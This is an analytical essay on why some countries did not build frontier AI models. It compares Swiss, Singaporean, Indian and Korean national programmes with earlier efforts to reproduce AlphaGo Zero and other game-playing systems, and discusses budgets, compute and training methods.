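The argument starts from the idea of a general-purpose technology. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding (2024) says such technologies keep improving, come to be used in many industries, and depend on other inventions to be useful. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only after factories had reorganised around it. Most of the economic gain therefore comes long after the invention, in ordinary firms, and goes to the countries whose firms adopt the technology most widely.

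Ding's evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. He argues that the United States overtook Britain and stayed ahead of Germany between 1870 and 1914 because it used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, even though it did not dominate the major inventions in electricity and chemicals. This contradicts the theory that countries rise by leading a few new industries, as Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund.

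Ding (2023) also tried to measure the two capacities in testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He divided the indicators in a 2020 index of national innovation into two groups and averaged each country's world rankings.

| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

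On this view, China's laboratories make its economic prospects look better than they are. For a smaller country, the advice would be to train many people in "good-enough" AI engineering. Ding's example is a developer who fine-tunes an open model on an industry's data and shows how a company could use the model.

The historical evidence covers only a few great powers, so it may not apply to Switzerland or Singapore. The argument is also about economic growth, and Ding told the senators that it applies less to military power, national prestige and control over supply chains. The capacities to invent and to adopt technology are also linked, since he accepts that a pioneer has a head start in adoption and that foreign inventions are hard to absorb without tacit knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal made the same point about firms, which implies that a country may need to train some models of its own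 to use other people's well.

### The case for a national model

A country that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it, as foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos did in 2026. India's finance ministry described this danger in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its Economic Survey for 2025–26. The ministry expects governments to use AI as a bargaining tool, as they already use semiconductors and critical minerals, and warns that dependence could limit India's diplomatic choices.

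This case is stronger when the foreign model is a paid service, which its provider can withdraw overnight. A downloaded model keeps working, so a ministry that worries about losing access could run a Chinese or American open-weight model on its own computers. The ministry still would not know what data the developer had used, and it would have no newer model to move to if companies such as Alibaba stopped publishing theirs. A national team can help with both problems without being near the frontier. But a national model that is a year behind cannot replace a frontier model in work where the difference matters, such as defending computer networks against attackers who have the better model.

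Countries that give up on training models still depend on chips to run them. In November 2026 the United States introduced new licensing requirements for sales of advanced chips to Singapore, according to CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026).

Ding and the advocates of national models can agree about most of the economics. They disagree mainly about how likely a cut-off is and how much damage it would do.

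### Switzerland: openness as the aim

The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, began in December 2023. EPFL's announcement, *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, promised transparent, open-source language models and did not mention matching OpenAI. The initiative received 10 million GPU-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. That much computing time would cost $15 million to $30 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume. The ETH Board, which governs both universities, added 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*.

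EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and published the data and code as well as the parameters. According to their paper, *Apertus* (2025), they used only public data and removed pages from websites that had opted out, including those that opted out after the data was collected. A team trying to top a ranking would have little reason to accept these limits on its data.

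A lack of computing power did not keep Apertus from matching R1. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, needed roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. The Swiss team therefore used about 50% more computation than DeepSeek, but its model had no reasoning mode.

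Apertus 1.5 added a reasoning mode on 24 July 2026, 22 months after o1-preview. The mode raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a training process that includes reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and acknowledge that fully open models still trail those whose developers publish only the parameters. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said at the release that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026). The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

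Schlag's remark matches the aims announced two and a half years earlier. Without that match it would be weak evidence, since any team that had fallen behind might say the same. Switzerland is the clearest case of a country that had the chips to try to reproduce R1 and used them for something else. Reasoning could still have arrived late partly because the team had little experience with reinforcement learning.

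### Singapore: regional languages

In December 2023 Singapore committed S$70 million (US$52 million) to a two-year national programme. *Singapore Budgets USD52M to Train LLM* (Mah, 2023) describes a planned model of 30 billion to 50 billion parameters that could handle Southeast Asian languages in text and speech. The leading models were already far larger.

The programme's main text model is SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. In November 2025 the minister Tan Kiat How said it was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" (Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). By then its developers had switched from Meta's models to Alibaba's. For a later version, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* lists only post-training, on an Alibaba base model.

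A lack of money does not seem to explain this choice. Singapore plans to spend more than US$779 million on public AI research by 2030, about 15 times the programme's budget, and some of it will help industries adopt AI, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research*. Ministers also defend borrowing technology as a policy. In June 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, described sovereignty in AI as the freedom to make smart choices, and advised countries to judge technology by what it can do rather than its origin (AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026)).

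Singapore never announced an attempt to reach the frontier, though it may have retreated from a smaller goal, such as pre-training its own base model. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the programme had met its objectives and which measures the government used to judge it. The ministry's written answer, MDDI (2026), mentions the skills engineers had gained and users such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore, but gives no targets or scores.

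### India: two official aims

India's record is more contradictory. In February 2025 the government was planning a domestic foundation model "on the lines of US and China", according to *AI Mission to Take Off with Fresh Allocation* (Grover, 2025). Around the end of that year, the government's press office, PIB, still gave the aim as "sovereign capability and global competitiveness in generative AI".

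India's Economic Survey, published in January 2026, called the cost of closing the gap with the leaders prohibitive and recommended small, industry-specific models that can run on phones and ordinary computers. The finance ministry still saw some value in the larger projects already under way, because they would teach Indian engineers how to make such models.

India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of about ₹10,300 crore (a little over $1 billion) over five years. The average per year is more than MiniMax spent on research computing, but only about 40% of the budget is for computing. The annual figures in Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget* and Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) are much lower than that average.

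| Financial year | Original budget (₹ crore) | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | – |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – |

Even if the mission spends everything now planned, it will have used about 18% of its money after three years. Das reported in Business Standard that the finance ministry cut the IT ministry's 2026–27 allocation because spending had been low on several schemes, including this one. The low spending came before the Survey's advice, so it looks more like slow delivery than a decision to do something else.

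The programme still supports large models. More than 85% of its computing subsidy has gone to developers of Indian generative models, according to Takshashila Institution. They include Sarvam and BharatGen, which plans a trillion-parameter model, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*. India is therefore still trying to compete, although its finance ministry recommends pursuing other goals.

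The Survey's reasons include scarce capital, limited computing power and American export controls. To examine these limits, the finance ministry ran a stress test that simulated ten years of data-centre construction and assumed uncertain access to chips. Even with easy credit, many of the simulated operators spent much of the period waiting for chips. That result is unsurprising given the assumption, but the test shows what the ministry was worried about. Kapoor and Saad write that high costs and barriers to entry are "forcing a realignment" of India's ambitions. A choice made for these reasons is largely an effect of limited computing power and capital, so treating it as a separate explanation would count the same obstacles twice.

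### Telling a refusal from a failure

Documents written before anyone knew the outcome are the best evidence of whether a country chose not to compete, because a government that tried and fell short has good reason to say later that it never wanted to.

| Record | If the country declined | If it tried and fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Aims before training began | Languages, openness or wider use | A target score or rank, or parity with named foreign models |
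| Tenders and grants | Money for adapting models or for many small projects | Thousands of chips reserved for one developer |
| Budget | Modest, and mostly spent | Large, then cut, unspent or moved elsewhere |
| Largest training run | Well within the available computing power | Close to the limit, perhaps with abandoned runs |
| Later statements | The same aim | A lower aim, announced after weak results |

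Switzerland's stated aims fit the middle column, though Apertus was a large run for a public project. Singapore fits it too, but the original tender is needed to establish whether its programme was meant to pre-train a base model. India's early aims and unspent budget fit the right-hand column, but its later statements don't, because the IT ministry has not lowered its programme's aim.

More of these records are needed to tell whether Japan chose not to compete. Its public computer ABCI 3.0 has had 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips since January 2025, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. A team using all of them could repeat the 2.8 million GPU-hours of computation behind R1-Zero and its base model in about 19 days, even if the chips were only as fast as DeepSeek's H800s. Japan evidently had enough chips to try, but that does not show whether anyone asked to use them this way and was refused, tried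 and failed, or never asked.

Government records also cover only part of the question, because companies train most frontier models. A Swiss or Japanese company could have tried to match R1 whatever its government wanted. Evidence about companies would have to come from funding proposals, investors' reasons for rejecting them, and bookings of large blocks of chips, and most of this information is private.

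## The earlier record in game-playing systems

Before language models, the best-known results in reinforcement learning came from games. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI published methods that matched or beat leading human players at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, and other developers tried to match those results. Most of those attempts are on record, and enough time has passed to know how they ended. Go is especially useful because a lack of training data cannot explain why an attempt fell short.

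### Perfect tasks and a perfect grader

DeepMind's first AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned partly from records of human games, and it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. This version started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

Its neural network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability, p. It also estimates a value, v, from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). Training repeats three steps.

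1. Before each move, the program follows 1,600 possible continuations, guided by the network, and counts how often it tried each move. The counts give new move probabilities, π, which are usually better than p.
2. When the game ends, the rules decide the winner. The result z for each position is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this quantity:

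loss = (z − v)² − (sum over moves of π × log p) + a small penalty for large parameters

If the network estimates v = 0.6, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, when the player loses and (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, when the player wins. The second term is smallest when p equals π, so the network learns to predict the search's result, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that a program trained for three days over 4.9 million games won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. A program with a larger network, trained for 40 days over 29 million games, won 89–11 against a later version of AlphaGo.

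In game-playing systems, the grader and the tasks are both free. The rules of the game determine the result without error, and the tasks never become too easy because the opponent improves along with the program. Developers of language models have to build or buy both the grader and the tasks. If a team with the AlphaGo Zero paper failed to match its results, the reason had to be a lack of computing power, know-how (including whatever the paper left out) or interest.

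### The first followers in Go

Tencent, the Chinese internet and games company, began work on its Go program Fine Art before AlphaGo Zero existed. The team's leader, Liu Yongsheng, told Synced (2017) that 13 people had spent about a year on it, largely following the AlphaGo paper of January 2016. By November 2016 Fine Art was beating world champions online. In March 2017 it defeated Japan's DeepZenGo to win the UEC Cup, a computer tournament in Tokyo with 30 entrants (Yang, 2017, *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go*). Liu found it hard to judge the program's weaknesses once ordinary players could no longer beat it, and Tencent used professional players to find them. He did not complain of missing details.

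AlphaGo Zero's method needed far more computing power. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, a version that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network.

Two large companies nevertheless caught up within about six months. Translation engineers at WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, built PhoenixGo, according to TechNode (2018). It was playing online by January 2018, and in late April it won a tournament in Fuzhou, beating both Fine Art and Leela Zero, as *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* records. The engineers had no special knowledge of Go. The WeChat Backend Team's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources* credits DeepMind's paper and thousands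 of idle servers with making the project possible.

In the same month, Facebook's ELF OpenGo beat four of the world's top 30 professionals 20–0. Facebook released the code and the trained network on 2 May.

Leela Zero made up for a shortage of chips by having volunteers run the program on their own computers and pool the games it played against itself. In late April 2018 it was the strongest open-source Go program, yet it lost 980 of 998 games to ELF OpenGo. It later surpassed ELF OpenGo, partly by training on games that ELF OpenGo's networks had generated, an early case of a weaker program learning from a stronger one's outputs.

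### What the Go papers left out

DeepMind published neither code nor trained networks. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) list several details they could not find in the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers, including the constant that balances trying new moves against following up promising ones, and the "virtual loss" that stops parallel searches from all examining the same move. DeepMind had also not stated how many recent games AlphaZero kept for training, or how many chips generated AlphaGo Zero's games.

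The team could find workable values by experiment. With the virtual loss set to 0.1, the program won 22% of its games against a copy set to 1. At 0.5 it won 49%, so a guess within a factor of two could be good enough.

How to run the system was harder to learn from a paper. At one stage the network overrated White's chances, so the program resigned too early when playing Black. This made the training games less varied and risked making the error worse. The team corrected it by training on equal numbers of Black and White wins. A game also took about an hour on their chips, while the training software produced a new network every 10 to 15 minutes, so the network that started a game was several versions old by the end. Developers of reasoning models later faced the same problem, known as stale rollouts.

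Facebook's engineers even had trouble reproducing their own result. They had changed the code while training the network that beat the professionals, so they could not repeat that run and had to train another network. In his talk *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian named three obstacles, which were missing details, the enormous amount of computing required, and the complicated distributed software.

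### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

KataGo, written by David Wu of the American trading firm Jane Street, sharply reduced the computation needed to train a strong Go program. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares its training with that of earlier programs. ELF OpenGo had used 2,000 Nvidia V100 chips for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years. The comparison is fair because both programs used the same type of chip. AlphaZero's run took about 41 TPU-years, but a TPU-year is a different amount of computation.

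To find out where the saving came from, Wu removed one technique at a time in runs of about two days and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point of the board, and the final score | 1.65 |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Giving the network some Go-specific information | 1.55 |
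| Searching deeply on some moves and briefly on the rest | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 |

The first technique makes the feedback more detailed. From a loss alone, the network can learn only that something went wrong, but the ownership of each point shows which part of the board it misjudged. The fourth works because each game gives only one result to learn from, and shorter searches produce more games with the same amount of computation.

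The speed-ups multiply to about 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu suspects some techniques would have helped more in longer runs, and he attributes part of the remaining gap to differences in software and hardware set-up. He could not test this because he lacked the thousands of chips needed to repeat the earlier runs.

| Program | Developer | Country | Result it followed | Lag | Training hardware |
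|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art | Tencent | China | AlphaGo | 9 months to beating world champions online | Tencent's cloud |
| PhoenixGo | Tencent (WeChat) | China | AlphaGo Zero | 6 months | Thousands of idle servers |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | United States | AlphaGo Zero | 6 months | 2,000 GPUs for two weeks |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers | No single country | AlphaGo Zero | At most 16 months | Volunteers' computers |
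| KataGo | David Wu | United States | AlphaGo Zero | 16 months to the first paper | About 27 GPUs for 19 days |

### Whether strong Go programs spread

There is little sign that a fiftyfold fall in the computing power required brought strong programs from many more countries, as it should have if computing power had been the only obstacle. The field was already international before KataGo. The Fuzhou tournament of April 2018 had entrants from China, Japan, South Korea, Europe and the United States, according to 李 and 路 in *微信团队开源围棋AI技术PhoenixGo,复现AlphaGo Zero论文*. Nobody seems to have counted strong programs by country since then. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and PhoenixGo, all from 2017 or 2018, among the open reimplementations.

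Individuals did become able to train good programs. Wu reports that several people used his KataGo code to train programs from scratch to strong amateur level in days on a single GPU. But KataGo's trained networks were also free and already superhuman, so few people had a reason to train a rival. Free models such as Kimi K3 weaken the case for training a national language model in the same way.

Staying ahead also continued to require a lot of compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times the 513 GPU-days KataGo had needed to surpass ELF OpenGo.

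### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources and build armies without seeing most of what their opponent is doing. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top human league, in 2019. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes Tencent's attempt to follow it with far fewer chips. The paper also gives the hardware for OpenAI Five, a system trained to play the team game Dota 2.

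| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's country | United States | United Kingdom (American-owned) | China |
| Scope | Dota 2 | All three StarCraft II races, four maps | One race, one map |
| AI chips | 1,536 GPUs | 3,072 TPU cores | 144 GPUs |
| Processor cores | 172,800 | 50,400 | 13,440 |
| Training time | – | 44 days | 57 days |
| Human games used | – | 971,000 | 309,571 |

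AlphaStar trained in a "league", in which a main agent played against copies of itself and against exploiters, agents that look for its weaknesses. Tencent first copied this arrangement as closely as its hardware allowed, but it generated games at 1/73 of DeepMind's speed. AlphaStar's league exploiters started afresh about every two days. For Tencent, the same amount of training would have taken more than ten days, and exploiters with less training were too weak to challenge the main agent. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two simple early attacks.

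Tencent then changed the method. It started some exploiters from copies that had each learned a particular human strategy, hand-coded a few facts about the game into the training, and gradually let the main agent move away from imitating people. The resulting agent won all 24 games against two players in the Master league, one level below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters.

This was a success, though at a much narrower task than AlphaStar's. It does not prove that the faithful copy failed for lack of computing power. Tencent's agent began from a weaker imitation of human play than DeepMind's did, which Han and colleagues attribute to its smaller network and to their use of games between players of a single race. The quality of the human data could therefore have mattered, unlike in Go.

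Tencent's 57-day StarCraft II run used about 197,000 V100 GPU-hours, 16 times as many as KataGo's 19-day run. Tencent published the code and the trained agent, and DI-star, another Chinese project, later released its own StarCraft II agent. Tencent could not measure its agent's official rank because that required permission from Blizzard, the game's publisher.

### Team games

OpenAI Five needed a large engineering effort as well as chips. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists 25 people who worked on the five-player system or its one-on-one predecessor. Their tasks included building software for training across many machines and the tools OpenAI called "surgery".

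Tencent produced the closest Chinese counterpart to OpenAI Five, for its own mobile game *Honor of Kings*. The system in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) could play 40 characters. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that it won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against other top players. The review also notes that *Honor of Kings* is simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map and shorter matches. Tencent showed that it could build a system of this type, but it did not reproduce OpenAI Five.

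Tencent also had the advantage of owning the game environment, which an outside laboratory would have needed its permission to use. The game's executive producer is an author of *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020), which describes a related agent. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the training system for the one-on-one version ran the game's core program directly and collected about 500 years of play per day for each character.

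### Computing power, know-how and interest

The Go record supports the view that computing power was the main early obstacle. The companies with thousands of spare machines matched AlphaGo Zero in about six months, while the volunteers, who had the same paper, took longer. Wu then used 27 chips to match what Facebook had done with 2,000. He did this with better ideas, so his result also shows that know-how can replace a great deal of computing power once somebody has found and published the improvements.

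Experience running large systems mattered more than knowledge of Go. WeChat's engineers had plenty of that experience but did not know Go, and their program beat Fine Art, whose team had professional players to advise it. The published papers had gaps, but they were enough for experienced engineers.

Interest in Go influenced who tried to build strong programs. Go is part of the culture in China, Japan and South Korea, and China's national team adopted Fine Art as its official training program in 2018 (Sixth Tone, 2018). France had a leading program, Crazy Stone, because of one long-running project. A country may be missing from the tournament lists only because nobody there cared to enter.

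These causes are more difficult to tell apart in the harder games. Tencent built Fine Art, PhoenixGo, TStarBot-X and the *Honor of Kings* agent, so the Chinese record is largely Tencent's. The company had the chips, the engineers and, as a games publisher, a commercial reason to use them.

### From games to language models

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from a random network, a reasoning model starts from a base model that already took a lot of computing power to train. A fiftyfold saving like KataGo's, applied just to R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, would have reduced the total computing power by only about 3.5%, because that stage used so little of it. The same saving would reduce the total more for newer models, where reinforcement learning takes a larger share.

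KataGo's saving also depended partly on the rules of Go, which settle who owns each point at the end of every game and so make it possible to predict ownership. A program can't calculate a comparable breakdown of a business report, so developers of language models would have to pay for such detailed feedback.

The level of play that researchers had to match in Go also stayed the same, while the frontier in language models keeps advancing. Human professionals did not become several times better between 2017 and 2019, and the strength of ELF OpenGo's network did not change after its release.

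DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's algorithm in *Nature* when it announced the program, and had little to lose commercially by doing so. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, and language models now earn their developers billions of dollars. The six-month lags in Go are therefore a reasonable guide to how fast a well-equipped company can reproduce a published method, but a poor guide to how fast it can match a secret one.

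## Cases where one factor was held roughly constant: South Korea, Meta and xAI

Comparisons between language models are less clean than those in Go, where tasks and graders were free, but a few hold one factor nearly constant. In South Korea, four teams trained models for the same government deadline. In the United States, Meta and xAI both had huge numbers of chips but very different records.

### The Korean competition

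South Korea's science ministry launched its competition for a national AI model in 2025. The original target was about 95% of the performance of the leading global models (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, the phone company SK Telecom, the startup Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, then changed its rules to admit a replacement, the startup Motif Technologies.

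The government lent chips to the teams, but not equally. 한 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3파전 돌입…정예팀에 B200 3천장 푼다* that Motif had 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips, LG had 512, and Upstage had 512 of the older H100s, which are less than half as fast. SK Telecom got none because it was renting out chips to the government's programme. For the second half of 2026, each remaining team gets about 1,000 B200s.

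The ministry judged the four models in August. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the full results, and the table adds each model's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

| Team | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
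| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif 3, the model that the ministry eliminated, ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

None of the teams came near the original 95% target, at least on this index. The leading model scored 63 that month, so the target would have been about 60. Motif reached 75% of the leader's score and LG reached 49%.

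Motif objected to the result, partly because its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the ministry's scoring, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). The index counted for 25 of the 100 points, so each index point was worth a quarter of a point. The other 15 benchmark points came from a Korean government agency's tests, where Motif trailed SK Telecom, 12.7 to 13.4.

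The expert ratings are weak evidence of model quality because they also took practical use into account. The ministry praised SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments and Upstage for its work with the internet portal Daum, both of which would be hard for a small startup to match. Motif's low user ratings are stronger evidence, though less so if the testers knew whose model they were using. Motif asked the ministry to disclose whether they did.

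### How Motif made its model

The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters that uses only 13.2 billion of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 384 small networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks eight of them for each token. Training computation depends mainly on the parameters in use, so the usual estimate for pre-training on 12.5 trillion tokens is:

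6 × 13.2 billion × 12.5 trillion ≈ 10²⁴ operations

That is about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Running at 25% of their peak 16-bit speed, Motif's 768 government chips could do this much computation in about 27 days. The team also saved computation by designing a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that fits more text into each token. With other developers' tokenizers, the same text would have come to more than 15 trillion tokens.

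About 70% of the pre-training data came from free Nvidia datasets. Nvidia also supplied most of the data for supervised fine-tuning, and its free software ran the reinforcement learning and provided the graders. Motif wrote an add-on to make its own training code work with that software.

Motif used GRPO for reinforcement learning, with many of the changes that ByteDance had published in March 2025, including the upper clipping limit of 0.28 and equal weight for every token. Motif also dropped questions that its model always or never solved. ByteDance did this during training, while Motif tested each question four to eight times beforehand.

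Motif's training tasks fell into 13 domains, whose graders differed greatly in speed and in how noisy their rewards were. The team therefore grouped the domains into six separate training runs, each of which produced a specialist "teacher" model. It trained a seventh teacher, for software engineering, by supervised fine-tuning on attempts that had passed their tests.

| Teacher | How the grader sets the reward |
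|---|---|
| Using tools in a command line | 1 if the task succeeds within 100 turns and one hour, otherwise 0 |
| Professional documents | A language model compares the result with a reference, in both orders: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss |
| Long texts and admitting ignorance | 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 if partly correct, 0.333 for declining to answer, 0 if wrong |
| Mathematics | Checking software, or a language model for proofs |
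| Code and science | Tests run on the program, or a language model where tests are unreliable |
| Chat | A language model applies a list of criteria for good Korean, and answers of medium length earn more |

The reward in the third row can teach a model when to guess. Without partial credit, an answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, while declining earns 0.333, so the model does best by answering only when it is more than one-third sure.

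The last stage combined the seven teachers into one model. The combined model, or student, wrote its own answer to a question, and the teacher for that subject then calculated how probable it would have found each token. The signal for a token was:

d = log (teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, d is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.1, d is −0.69 and training makes the token less likely. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student always trains on its own attempts, so it can learn to recover from its mistakes.

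Most of this recipe was public, but running it still took judgement. During pre-training, the routers in some early layers occasionally began to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. The team had built a monitoring system that caught this, and they repaired each faulty router by overwriting it with one from a neighbouring layer.

### Fourteen people and their background

In July, Motif said that a startup with 30 developers had built the model in around five months with about 700 government chips (서 (2026), in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"*). The actual number of developers seems to be smaller. In November, chief executive Lim Jung-hwan said the company had 31 staff in total, 14 of whom work on models, the same number as during the competition (서 (2026), in *엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프…"내년 1분기부터 수익 창출"*).

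The computing power was also cheap. The ministry values the use of 1,000 B200s for six months at about 40 billion won, or $30 million. At that rate, 768 chips for five months would cost about $19 million. MiniMax spent more than seven times as much on research computing in a year. The $19 million excludes salaries, purchased data and any chips that Motif rented for itself.

The company was small but had related experience. It split off in February 2025 from Moreh, a Korean company that makes software for running large groups of AI chips. Moreh has operated about 2,000 AMD chips since 2021, according to *모레, 도쿄 AMD 행사서 추론 운영 기술 공개* (최, 2026). Motif had also trained and published a smaller language model in 2025. It is not known how many of the 14 had worked on Moreh's cluster, and AMD's chips need different software from Nvidia's. Still, this background fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of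 absorptive capacity.

Lim credits the company's energy. He cites a former employee who moved to another Korean AI developer and found its chips sat idle by comparison. This account is second-hand and comes from a competitor, but the organisational explanation predicts this kind of difference.

### Did Motif train for the test?

AfterQuery, an American company that sells data for improving weak areas of AI models, announced that it had been Motif 3's "sole data partner" (서, 2026, *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*). The company highlighted the model's results on several benchmarks, two of which are in the current Intelligence Index. Lim replied that Motif had bought varied agent tasks to make the model more useful in general, and that higher scores naturally followed.

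The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). That makes leaked answers unlikely but does not rule out heavy training on similar tasks.

There are signs of such practice. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (서, 2026) lists the nine tests in the index, which include command-line tasks, professional documents, long texts, scientific programming and a test that penalises false answers. Motif's teachers covered all five. Users also want these things, so the overlap alone proves little.

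Motif 3's results are uneven. Against five Chinese models, it had the best score on a banking test that requires tools (35.3%, with DeepSeek V4 Pro next at 30.1%) and was within a tenth of a point of the best on command-line tasks. It came last on scientific programming and graduate-level science questions. The banking and command-line tests are the two in the current index that AfterQuery had highlighted. Either narrow practice or good agent training on a fairly small base model would produce this pattern.

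Motif estimated in July that it was three to five months behind the world's leaders. An early version of Motif 3 had just matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's index score, three months after that model's release. But CAISI had found that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind on tests that included unpublished ones. If Motif 3 does as much worse on such tests as DeepSeek's model did, Motif was closer to 11 months behind.

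### What the Korean comparison can separate

All four teams could read the same papers, download the same data and buy from the same suppliers. AfterQuery had reportedly approached other teams in the competition. National access to knowledge and data therefore cannot explain why Motif scored 16 points more than LG.

Computing power might explain the scores. Motif's government chips had about 1.5 times the total computing power of LG's and more than three times that of Upstage's. But Upstage outscored LG with less than half of LG's government computing power, so the order of the scores does not simply follow the public allocation. Nobody outside the companies knows how many private chips each team used. LG and SK Telecom belong to large business groups that could afford many more than Motif.

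The teams also had different amounts of time and different aims. Motif joined about half a year after the others, which makes its lead more impressive, though a late starter can adopt newer methods from the start. LG scored highest on the benchmarks in the first round, with 33.6 points out of 40, but came last on the index in the second. Its rivals may have overtaken it, or it may have put more effort into the reliability and risk management that the ministry praised.

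Comparing Motif with laboratories in other countries is more informative than comparing the Korean teams with each other. Motif used free data, free software, published methods and roughly $19 million of government computing power, and built a model that outscored every French, Canadian, Emirati and Indian one. Laboratories in all those countries could have had the same inputs, but they may have lacked a team able to use them or a reason to try. The availability of the inputs also helped, because without Nvidia's data Motif would have needed more people and more time to collect most of its training text itself.

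### The frontier programme

The government concluded instead that it needed far more chips in one place. Its separate frontier programme has a proposed budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) and should begin in March 2027. About 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won would go on training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Private investors must match the government's money. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry plans to invite bids once parliament passes the budget and to choose the recipient around February.

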